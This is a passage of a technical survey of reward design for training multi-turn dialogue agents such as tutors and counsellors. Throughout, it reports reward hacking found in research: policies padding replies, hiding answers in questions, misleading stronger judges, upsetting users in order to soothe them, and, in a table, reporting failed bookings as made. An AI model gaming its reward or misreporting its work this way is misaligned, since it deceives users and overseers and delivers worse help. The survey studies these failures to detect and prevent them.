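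The rewards rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying. The model had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word, reaffirm details both speakers already knew, and ask needless clarifying questions. It also put several alternative replies in brackets within one message. All of these add content that might match the real reply. A message with three possible replies is more likely to contain something close to the real one, and the completeness criterion doesn't penalize the other two.

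Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with what the real speaker had said, without knowing which was which. They preferred the untrained model's reply 36.5 per cent of the time, but never preferred a reply from either model trained with the judge. Filters and a reward for appropriate length stopped some of the tricks but led to new ones.

The judge had passed a reasonable check beforehand. On 100 samples, its scores for these two criteria had a correlation above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose own scores correlated about as well with human ratings. But those samples did not come from a model trained to maximize the judge's scores. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. That doesn't show how reliable Claude would have been as the training judge, since training on its scores would have rewarded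 exploiting its own weaknesses.

Gandhi and colleagues got better results without a judge, by training the model to give a higher probability to the words people actually said. The annotators preferred the best of these models about half the time. This works when the goal is to imitate recorded speakers, but a counselling agent is supposed to help its patient, and a transcript doesn't show which replies helped.

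### How policies exploit a rubric

Splitting quality into separate criteria should make each decision easier for the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps with medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and, separately, with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

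Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, covers only criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy according to its judge. It is the weighted share of these that all three reference models reject. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

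The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things a reply implied but never stated, or passed replies that only addressed the right general topic. For example, if a criterion requires a drug's name and dose, a judge might pass a reply that gives only the name.

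Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for failures that even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss. They had the three reference models compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

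The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to things a reply should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or tedious, so a policy can raise its score by adding material. Replies did grow longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, because they did not train with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

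### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, their method ignores a random share of the criteria. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward becomes

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k.

All replies to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, since otherwise a reply could win just by being scored on easier criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies "well-organised" now earns a reward only in the steps that include that criterion. A reply that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain.

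Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then measured quality on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the largest model without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The next table shows the stronger judge's average score for that model late in training.

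| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than dropping none.

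Rubrics often state one requirement twice in different words. If each criterion drops out independently with probability 0.5, at least one of the two copies remains 75 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, so that the requirement remains only 50 per cent of the time, and this improved the results further. Neither method adds missing criteria, so if a rubric hardly mentions false claims, a random half of it will hardly mention them either.

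These rubric experiments scored single answers to single questions. In a conversation, the same incentive to include everything could lead a counsellor to raise every relevant topic in each turn, similar to the behaviour the preference model rewarded.

### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Mathematics is a cleaner test of judge strength because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school problems with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The figures below are for a policy with half a billion parameters and Qwen judges of three sizes.

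| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge prevented the damage but did not make the policy better at mathematics. A reward based on the correct answers gave this policy no clear improvement either. For a policy three times as large, that reward raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced a clear gain. The largest judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge's size also did not reliably predict its strength: among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, one from another family was fooled about twice as deeply as the Qwen judge.

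A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be misleading too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two judges from earlier research. Policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one. To study this, Lyu and colleagues had taught the policies to produce certain worthless answers occasionally, such as the words "Thought process:" and nothing else. They found that the first flaw a policy exploits is the one with the highest *exposure*:

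exposure = how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it.

A flaw that appears in 4 per cent of replies and gets past the judge 60 per cent of the time is rewarded in 2.4 per cent of replies. One that appears in 1 per cent and gets past the judge 90 per cent of the time is rewarded in 0.9 per cent, so training finds the more common flaw sooner. Ranking flaws by exposure, the share of replies in which each is rewarded, identified the flaw that was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. Ranking them by the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six. Such flaws barely affect the results of an accuracy test, because ordinary answers seldom contain them.

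A judge can also reason in writing before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale trained judges of various sizes to imitate a much larger model. They then trained policies with these judges and used the larger model to check the policies. Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. Using a larger judge only delayed the hacking, and giving a judge rubrics written by the large model did not prevent it.

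Policies trained with the best reasoning judges scored highly with the large model, but when Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the policies had learned to write replies that misled it. The same method worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a different model but also from OpenAI. An eight-billion-parameter model beat the benchmark's standard comparison model in about 90 per cent of creative-writing tasks and ranked above several far more capable systems. High marks from a stronger judge therefore do not prove quality, even when that judge played no direct part in the training.

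### Does it help to ask several judges?

If judges make different mistakes, a reply that fools one may not fool the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several preference models reduced reward hacking, and reduced it more when each model had its own pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Some hacking remained because all the models shared some errors.

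Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much these common errors matter. Suppose that J judges each have errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is then

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four judges reduces the variance to a quarter. If ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce it only to 0.625, and a hundred judges to 0.505. Averaging doesn't remove the error the judges share, and training can still exploit it. The mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found in both of their judges suggest that ρ may be well above zero for rubrics. It is probably even higher when one model gives several verdicts, as in the ETH tutor's reward.

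*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward that averaged four models' judgments of solutions to school mathematics problems. The models came from different developers, and one of them was the model being trained. The average gave a smoother reward than a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Some designs also use the disagreement between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes making the spread of their scores part of the reward, which can reduce the credit for replies that impress only some of them. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges make. If three judges each give 8 out of 10 to a counselling reply that deserves 5, their scores are the same as if it deserved 8. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores cannot identify a shared error without further assumptions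 or a measurement from outside the group. In counselling, that measurement could come from psychologists who read the replies a policy writes late in training, when its replies differ most from those in the pairs the psychologists originally compared.

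## Dividing one outcome among many turns

A test, a customer or a panel of judges may give a whole conversation a single score, even though it contains many messages. Suppose the tutor sends ten messages in the lesson on 3(x + 4) = 27. The student starts with a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem, and the first three messages don't change that. The fourth asks her to put x = 1 into both expressions. She sees her mistake, and her chance rises to 80 per cent. The last six messages are friendly but don't affect her chance. She then solves the problem, so the lesson scores 1.

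If the lessons in the group average 0.5, GRPO gives all ten messages an advantage of +0.5. An ideal division would give the fourth message 0.6, the amount by which it raised her chance, and the other nine zero.

When all ten messages in a lesson get equal credit, it takes many lessons to separate the effect of one message from luck and from the effects of the other nine. Longer conversations require more lessons.

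### Crediting each message with what follows

A message can't affect rewards that came before it. *Reward-to-go* therefore credits a message in turn t only with the rewards from that turn onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r_T,

where T is the last turn and γ is the factor by which each further turn counts for less. If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, every message gets the same credit again. If γ = 0.9, the last message gets 1 and the fourth of ten gets 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the decisive question earns about half as much as the goodbye. Reward-to-go helps mainly when some rewards arrive along the way.

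Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared ways of using such intermediate rewards. They built eight kinds of task with simulated users, such as booking travel to suit unstated preferences or guessing what the user is thinking of. They separated the score for a whole dialogue, which GRPO compares within a group, from the credit for each turn. The dialogue's score was either the plain sum of its rewards or a discounted sum, Σ γ^(t−1) r_t, which is larger when the rewards come early. The credit for a turn followed one of four schemes:

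| Scheme | Credit for turn t |
|---|---|
| Naive | r_t |
| Equal | The same for every turn |
| Reward-to-go | G_t |
| Exponential | 0.5 + 0.5 (1 − e^(−k·r_t)) / (1 − e^(−k)) |

The exponential scheme maps rewards between 0 and 1 to the range from 0.5 to 1 so that small rewards still count. The parameter k sets the shape of the curve.

The naive scheme made training collapse. In the guessing game, only the correct guess earns a reward, so a good question earns nothing. Once the algorithm subtracts the group's average, the question's credit is negative, and training discourages the questions that make the correct guess possible.

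Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes with the other schemes. The table gives the models' average scores over all eight kinds of task.

| Credit for turns | Dialogue score | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Exponential | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

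Dividing credit equally among turns and using a discounted dialogue score gave the highest average scores at both model sizes. Changing the dialogue score from a plain sum to a discounted one raised the average score by about 0.06, while dividing the credit unevenly lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04. Almost half of the test cases involve travel booking, so that task strongly influences these averages. On the customer-service tasks, the larger model did best with the plain sum.

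The discounted score probably helped because it breaks ties. Suppose two dialogues each earn a single reward of 1, one in the second turn and the other in the eighth. Their plain sums are equal, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal. With γ = 0.9, they score 0.90 and 0.48. Rewarding speed suits a guessing game, but it could make a tutor teach worse, because the quickest way to get a correct answer from a student is to tell them the answer.

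Qian and colleagues explain why uneven credit did not help. The exponential scheme gives every unrewarded turn 0.5, whether its question was insightful or irrelevant. Reward-to-go assumes that turns close to a reward matter most, but the decisive turn may come much earlier. Both formulas use only the timing and size of the rewards, so they can't measure what a particular message changed.

### Simulating what would follow

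To find out what a message changes, a designer can try several messages at the same point and see where each one leads. Wu and colleagues do this in CollabLLM. They score a message m, given the conversation h and the user's goal g, by simulating several continuations with a language model as the user:

MR(m | h, g) = the average of R*(h + m + continuation | g).

R* scores the extended conversation:

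R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution. The second term penalises long conversations, with λ setting the penalty per token. An LLM judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

Suppose the tutor in the ten-message lesson is choosing between the question and a hint for its fourth message. If the student succeeds in three of four simulated continuations after the question and one of four after the hint, the question's success rate is 0.5 higher. The first three messages are the same for both, so they can't affect the comparison. But testing two candidates with four continuations each at every turn takes 80 simulations for one lesson, and each success rate still typically has an error of about 0.2.

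Wu and colleagues save computation by simulating only the next few turns of a conversation. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. One reply contains code based on several guesses, and another is a question about the details. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. A check for task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. When the scoring included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher. In a separate comparison on document editing, models trained with simulated turns did better than models trained on any of three immediate rewards, and simulating two turns gave the best balance of quality and computation.

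The final CollabLLM, trained from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, solved 16.5 per cent of difficult mathematics problems in conversation, compared with 12.5 per cent for the original model when prompted to be proactive. Its interactivity score in document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training reward also included a judge's mark for interactivity.

CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous test questions, up from 16 per cent before training. However, it directly answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions, down from 90 per cent, so the penalty for length evidently did not prevent it from asking needless questions.

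Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the original model with a proactive prompt, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People spent 10.4 per cent less time with it than with the original model and 15.6 per cent less than with the proactive prompt. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings of the original model fell while CollabLLM's rose. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study is good evidence that people preferred CollabLLM, but it doesn't show how much of that preference came from looking ahead, because nobody used a model trained on immediate rewards.

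### Learning the value of four moves

Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, make reinforcement learning more efficient by having the policy choose among kinds of message instead of exact wordings. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about the dialogue, such as whether the student sounds positive. These answers and some measures of the student's mathematical contributions are combined into 25 numbers that describe the student's state. The policy uses these numbers to choose whether to instruct, encourage or refocus the student, or ask a question, and Claude 3 Sonnet writes the message.

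The reward is +1 if the student solves the problem within 20 turns, −1 if not, and 0 in the turns before the end. The method learns a value Q(s, a) for making move a in state s, and training brings it towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the four possible moves a′. Suppose a question takes a confused student to a state worth 0.8, and an explanation takes her to one worth 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the question is worth 0.72 and the explanation 0.36, although neither ended the lesson. These estimates combine all recorded lessons that passed through similar states, so the credit for a question doesn't depend on how one student's lesson happened to end.

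Nam and colleagues simulated 3,000 lessons on a single problem about average speed, then added 2,500 in which the tutor tried moves that the first estimates favoured. In 300 test conversations about the same problem, the best policy succeeded substantially more often than a prompted tutor. On seven new problems, its advantage was not significant, and a policy that only imitated the additional lessons did better.

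The tutor also receives the full reward when it gives away the solution, and discounting makes an early giveaway score higher than patient teaching.

### Keeping two scales apart

A designer may want to reward the qualities of each message as well as the final outcome, but when the two rewards are added, one can outweigh the other. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a sales agent at the Chinese company Meituan. The agent earned a reward for making each message about 30 tokens long and a penalty for repeating itself or copying stock sales scripts. At the end, it earned a reward for a sale and lost points for breaking sales rules.

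Their method, DuCA, estimates a separate advantage for each kind of reward and puts the two on the same scale before adding them:

A = w₁ (A_turn − μ_turn)/σ_turn + w₂ (A_session − μ_session)/σ_session,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a batch and both weights are 1. Suppose the turn advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the session advantages 2. If the designer adds them first and then divides by their joint standard deviation, a message that is one standard deviation better than usual gains only 0.05. With separate scales it gains 1.

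In tests with simulated customers, DuCA made a sale in 24.44 per cent of conversations, compared with 22.88 per cent for GRPO. This 1.56-point difference is the 6.82 per cent relative improvement given in the paper's summary. But a version of DuCA that added the rewards together reached 24.13 per cent, so putting them on separate scales accounts for only about a fifth of the lead. The rest may come from other differences between the two methods, such as DuCA's learned estimates of how well a conversation is likely to go.

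Yang and colleagues also credit their method with reducing repetition between messages from 15.3 per cent under GRPO to 2.7 per cent. The version that added the rewards together repeated itself less, at 1.7 per cent, but using separate scales improved the score for following sales rules from 64.1 to 66.7. Training on whole conversations mattered much more than the scales. An agent trained on single exchanges made sales in 21.6 per cent of conversations and had a repetition rate of 41.8 per cent.

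### Measuring understanding at every turn

A tutor's turn-level reward can aim at learning itself. *UCO* treats a student's confidence in correct replies as a sign of understanding. After each message from the tutor, a stronger model writes several correct replies that the student might give. The program then calculates how probable the simulated student finds each one:

r_progress = ½ tanh(2 × log p) + ½ (similarity − 0.7).

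Here p is the highest probability the student assigns to any correct reply. Similarity measures how close in meaning the student's actual reply is to a correct one, and tanh keeps the first term within a limited range.

A second reward depends on how much help the tutor gives. It sorts hints into five levels, from an open question to a worked example, and estimates which level makes a correct reply most likely. The reward is highest when the tutor gives one level less help than that, so the student still has some work to do.

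On the ETH test, the UCO tutor raised the solve rate by 30.2 points and leaked the answer in 12.9 per cent of lessons. The ETH tutor with a penalty weight of 1.25 had raised it by 29.1 points and leaked in 15.1 per cent. When UCO was trained without the reward for progress, the gain in solve rate was 28.6 points and leaks rose by 2.7 points. Without the reward for the right level of help, the gain was 23.5 points and the tutor leaked in 20.2 per cent of lessons. The reward for the right level of help therefore seems to matter more than the reward for progress.

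The printed formula may explain this. If a correct reply has ten tokens and the student would choose each with probability 0.8, the tanh term is −0.9997, where −1 is the lowest value, so the measure hardly distinguishes a moderately confident student from a completely confused one.

Despite its name, the progress reward depends on the student's current level of confidence, not the change in it. A student who understands from the start produces a high reward at every turn, so a tutor could get more reward by continuing the lesson after the student has understood. UCO also adds up the rewards over the lesson and gives every message the same advantage, so it does not use the per-turn rewards to divide credit among the messages.

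### Upsetting the user in order to soothe them

Rewarding improvement instead of the current level can create a new way to game the reward. Suppose a support agent's simulated user has a calmness score between 0 and 1. In one dialogue, the score rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8. In another, the agent repeatedly upsets the user and then soothes them.

| Calm during the dialogue | Paying only for improvements | Paying for all changes |
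|---|---|---|
| 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 → 0.1 → 0.8 → 0.1 → 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | −0.3 + 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.4 |

If only improvements count, the second agent earns more than three times as much reward, even though it leaves the user no calmer. A tutor rewarded in a similar way could gain by confusing a student and then clearing up the confusion. Subtracting reward for every decline removes this advantage.

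Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same problem long before chatbots. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program was trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program received extra rewards for progress and learned to ride in circles to collect them repeatedly. This failure motivated a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell.

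### Why the extra payments cancel

The theorem concerns *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards during training to guide a policy towards an outcome. A designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that gives each state a number, such as the user's calm. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a conversation with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

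[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent's messages can change Φ(s_T) but not Φ(s₀), which describes the situation before the agent has said anything.

The theorem therefore requires Φ to be 0 in the final state of an episode. In the calm example with γ = 1, the last step then subtracts the final 0.8, so the extra rewards in both dialogues total 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Every conversation that starts at the same level of calm gets the same total, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best.

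Leaving out the last step, which counts the final calm as zero, changes the goal. Suppose a demanding lesson has an 80 per cent chance of success and leaves the student's calm at 0.3, while an easy one has a 50 per cent chance and leaves it at 0.8. Calm starts at 0.4 in both. If the final calm is included, the easy lesson earns 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.9 on average and the demanding one 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.7. If it is counted as zero, the easy lesson earns 0.1 and the demanding one 0.4, so the demanding lesson earns more, as it should.

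The same cancellation works from the middle of a conversation. If Q*(s, a) is the best total reward available after choosing message a in state s, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives its value with the extra rewards as

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The same Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every message the agent could send, so the best message stays the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form makes the wrong policy best for some combination of environment and original reward.

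The guarantee is only that shaping preserves whatever the outcome reward favours. If a tutor gets a reward of 1 when the student repeats a dictated answer, dictating is still the best policy after shaping. A faulty measure of calm is harmless as a potential, since any extra reward for false calm cancels out by the end of the conversation. But if the outcome reward also depends on the final calm, an agent can keep the extra reward it gets by flattering the user or making false promises.

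Shaping has no effect if every message in a lesson gets the same credit. All the lessons in a GRPO group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each lesson's reward, and this term cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean.

Shaping does help if each message is credited only with the rewards that come after it. With γ = 1, a message sent in state s receives the outcome minus Φ(s). If Φ is the student's chance of success in the ten-message lesson, the first four messages get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the last six get 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The friendly messages at the end get much less credit, but the three messages before the decisive question still get as much as the question itself.

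Crediting each message only with the change it makes in Φ would isolate the fourth message's effect. The credit is correct if Φ is the true average outcome from each state of the conversation. If Φ measures something else, such as the user's mood, a message that annoys the user now but helps later gets too little credit.

### Crediting each reply with a change of mood

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses changes of mood in this way. It contains 2,222 simulated conversations in which the model has to comfort someone, build rapport, repair trust after its own mistake, or stay firm but kind under pressure. After every reply, the simulated user updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for its negative emotion and one for the quality of the relationship. The outcome reward depends only on the final scores. It is 0 if they end where they started, +1 if they reach a realistic target for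 that conversation, and −1 if they reach a level that counts as failure.

The reward for a single reply is

r = ½ (−Δa/100) + ½ (Δb/100),

where Δ means the change since the previous turn. This is the change in a potential, Φ = (100 − a + b)/200, with γ = 1. Because falls count as well as rises, upsetting and soothing the user earns nothing extra in total.

Zhu and colleagues then combine this with the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole dialogue:

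A = A_dialogue + 15 (r − r̄),

where r̄ is the average of r over the dialogue's turns. Without subtracting r̄, a dialogue that ended in a better mood would earn a second reward for it on top of the outcome reward. Centring therefore does a similar job to the condition at the end of an episode.

However, the theorem does not cover this method, because the method does not credit a reply with the changes that follow it. Suppose a frank reply lowers Φ by 0.15 and the next reply raises it by 0.19, while in another dialogue two bland replies raise it by 0.01 each. The first dialogue ends better, so suppose its dialogue advantage is +1 and the other's is −1. The average change in the first dialogue is 0.02, so the frank reply gets 1 + 15(−0.15 − 0.02) = −1.55, while the first bland reply gets −1. Training therefore discourages the frank reply more than the bland one, even though the frank reply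 opened the better dialogue. Such reversals should be rare, since r usually differs from its average by only about 0.01. They are most likely when a good reply lowers Φ at first, as an honest refusal may.

The same feature discourages the upset-and-soothe strategy. The upsetting reply is penalised for the fall it causes, whatever the next reply gains.

Per-turn credit made a large difference in the experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the method removed. They multiplied the outcome scores by 100, and a score of 0 means that the user's state did not improve.

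| Training | All conversations | Staying firm under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | −21.4 |
| Full method | +22.4 | +0.2 |
| Without centring | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| Without per-turn credit | −4.9 | −16.0 |
| Without a limit on scaling | +14.4 | −11.1 |

Outcome rewards alone improved the model by 17.5 points, and per-turn credit added another 27.3. In UserRL, by contrast, uneven credit did slightly worse than equal credit. EIBench measures how the user changed after each reply, whereas the schemes in UserRL only rearranged rewards that were often zero. The last row of the table shows the result without the full method's limit on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Increasing the weight from 15 to 20 lowered the score.

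Qwen3-Max played the user in training and in these tests. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead, the trained model scored +16.6, compared with −23.7 before training, so it kept about 90 per cent of its gain. A 32-billion-parameter model kept only about half, improving by 13.1 points with DeepSeek and 25.3 with Qwen. It lost most in conversations about comfort and rapport, which Zhu and colleagues suggest depend more on what each simulator treats as warmth.

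People also ranked 15 existing models through more than 4,000 pairwise comparisons, and their ranking agreed well with the simulators' (a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen and 0.70 with DeepSeek). But none of those models had been through this training, so the agreement doesn't show that people would find the trained models better.

The risk that such a model could exploit the measure of mood is clearest in the conversations under pressure, where a good reply calms the user while keeping a necessary boundary. The outcome formula includes only the user's emotion and the relationship, with no check that the boundary held. If giving in pleases the simulated user, it raises both the per-turn reward and the final one.

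## Checking a reward before, during and after training

A designer can find some flaws by reading the reward's formula. EIBench's formula, for example, doesn't check whether the model held a boundary. Other flaws appear only in dialogues that become common through training, only with certain users, or only weeks later, when a student sits an exam. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and use the more demanding ones to look for flaws the first checks miss.

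### Before training

The first step is to list each term of the reward with the easiest way to raise it. Under the ETH reward, a tutor can raise the solve rate by stating the solution. It can get the judges' approval by saying almost nothing, or by putting the answer into a question. It can collect the 0.1 bonus for ending the lesson if it says goodbye in its first message.

The designer can then estimate whether cheating would earn more reward than honest teaching. If the judges accept a nearly empty lesson, a tutor that says goodbye at once earns about 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, because the student solves about a quarter of the problems unaided. An honest lesson that raises the solve rate to 0.5 and ends properly earns 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. But if the student is badly stuck, so that the solve rate rises only to 0.3 and the lesson runs out of turns, honest teaching earns 0.3, less than quitting. The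 designer should therefore watch for lessons on hard problems getting shorter.

Past cases are a good source of ideas for the list. Trained agents showed all the habits in this table, mostly in simulations.

| Habit | Reward that invites it | Visible sign | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictating the answer | Solving the lesson's own problem | Student repeats the tutor's result | New problem, tutor's messages hidden |
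| Hiding the answer in a question | Penalty for leaks a judge detects | Questions such as "2+3=?" | Judge with a stricter definition |
| Sending empty messages | Learning gain alone | Gains after silent lessons | Score of a tutor that says nothing |
| Encouraging instead of teaching | Engagement | Engagement rises, mastery stalls | Test of mastery |
| Overclaiming | Rating at the end of the chat | Claims missing from the product data | Rating after the outcome |
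| Reporting a failed booking as made | User ratings | Success message after a tool error | Booking database |
| Encouraging a few users' harmful urges | Thumbs-up | Almost none in the average rating | Same request, different user profiles |
| Stock openings | Preference model for single replies | Most replies begin with "Okay" | Rating of whole conversations |
| Padding | Rubric of things to include | Longer replies with more claims | Comparison without the rubric |
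| Phrasing that suits one simulator | Success with that simulator | Uneven success across simulators | Second simulator |

The next step is to write some of these cheats as dialogues and score them. For one algebra problem, a designer might write an honest lesson, a lesson that states the answer, one that hides the answer in a question, and one in which the tutor says nothing useful. The designer then scores each with the complete reward, including the student's test and the judges. If a cheat scores higher than the honest lesson, the reward needs to be fixed before training starts.

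Each dialogue needs more than one score because the student's attempts vary. With eight attempts and a true solve rate of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.18. Scoring two such dialogues 25 times each reduces the standard error of the difference between their average solve rates to 0.05. The set should also include honest lessons that look suspicious, such as one where the tutor confirms an answer the student has already found, to measure how often the judges reject good teaching.

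Replies written by hand to cheat a judge also test it better than ordinary replies do. Mahmoud and colleagues first tried candidate judges on an untrained model's replies and compared each decision with the majority view of three leading models. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters wrongly passed a criterion in 37.1 per cent of its medical decisions, enough to reject it as a judge. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 10.3 per cent, yet it was the weak judge that their policies later exploited.

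Designers won't think of every cheat, so they should also let the untrained model search for some. It holds many conversations from the same starting point, the reward ranks them, and someone reads the top few. If a cheat appears in a share p of the dialogues and always scores highest, the chance that it tops a ranking of n dialogues is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a cheat appears in 1 per cent of dialogues, the chance that a sample contains it at least once is 47 per cent with 64 dialogues and 92 per cent with 256. The designer ranks the dialogues by reward and reads only the few that score highest. Training also favours high-scoring dialogues, so reading these gives a quick preview of what it may reinforce.

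How often a model cheats before training doesn't show how soon cheating will take over during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. Some models that cheated more before training took longer to reach that point than models that had cheated less. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it varied between repeated runs of the same setup.

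Deng and colleagues used small pilot runs to predict when a larger model would start cheating in most attempts. They fitted a simple statistical simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to make predictions for a model with 4 billion. The typical error in the predicted median was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five full runs of the larger model. The simulator also helped them find an order of tasks that let training run almost twice as long before the model cheated in most attempts. These figures may not carry over to dialogue, because programming loopholes are easier to detect than a tutor's disguised hints. A pilot with a small model is still a sensible precaution before an expensive run.

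### During training

Reward rises both when training succeeds and when the policy hacks the reward. In their experiments on rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues therefore had both the training judge and a stronger outside judge, from another model family, grade the policy every 20 steps. The outside judge cost 20 times as much per token, making it too expensive to score every reply in training but affordable for occasional checks.

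On medical questions, the two judges' scores began to diverge at about step 240, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. The training reward did not show this problem. Late in training it averaged 98.0 per cent without dropout and 97.6 per cent with half of the criteria dropped, although the stronger judge preferred the policy trained with dropout.

Yang and colleagues look at whether the curves diverge and ignore the size of the gap, because a judge that is always ten points too generous raises its own whole curve but can't make another judge's curve fall. The method can fail if the stronger judge's own errors change as the policy changes, as happened when policies learned replies that misled even a stronger judge. A held-out measure that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, such as a transfer test for a tutor or the true utility of a purchase in a simulated shop, is therefore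 better where one exists.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten replies to each of 300 prompts, and calculated how probable the policy would find the same replies without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average difference per token:

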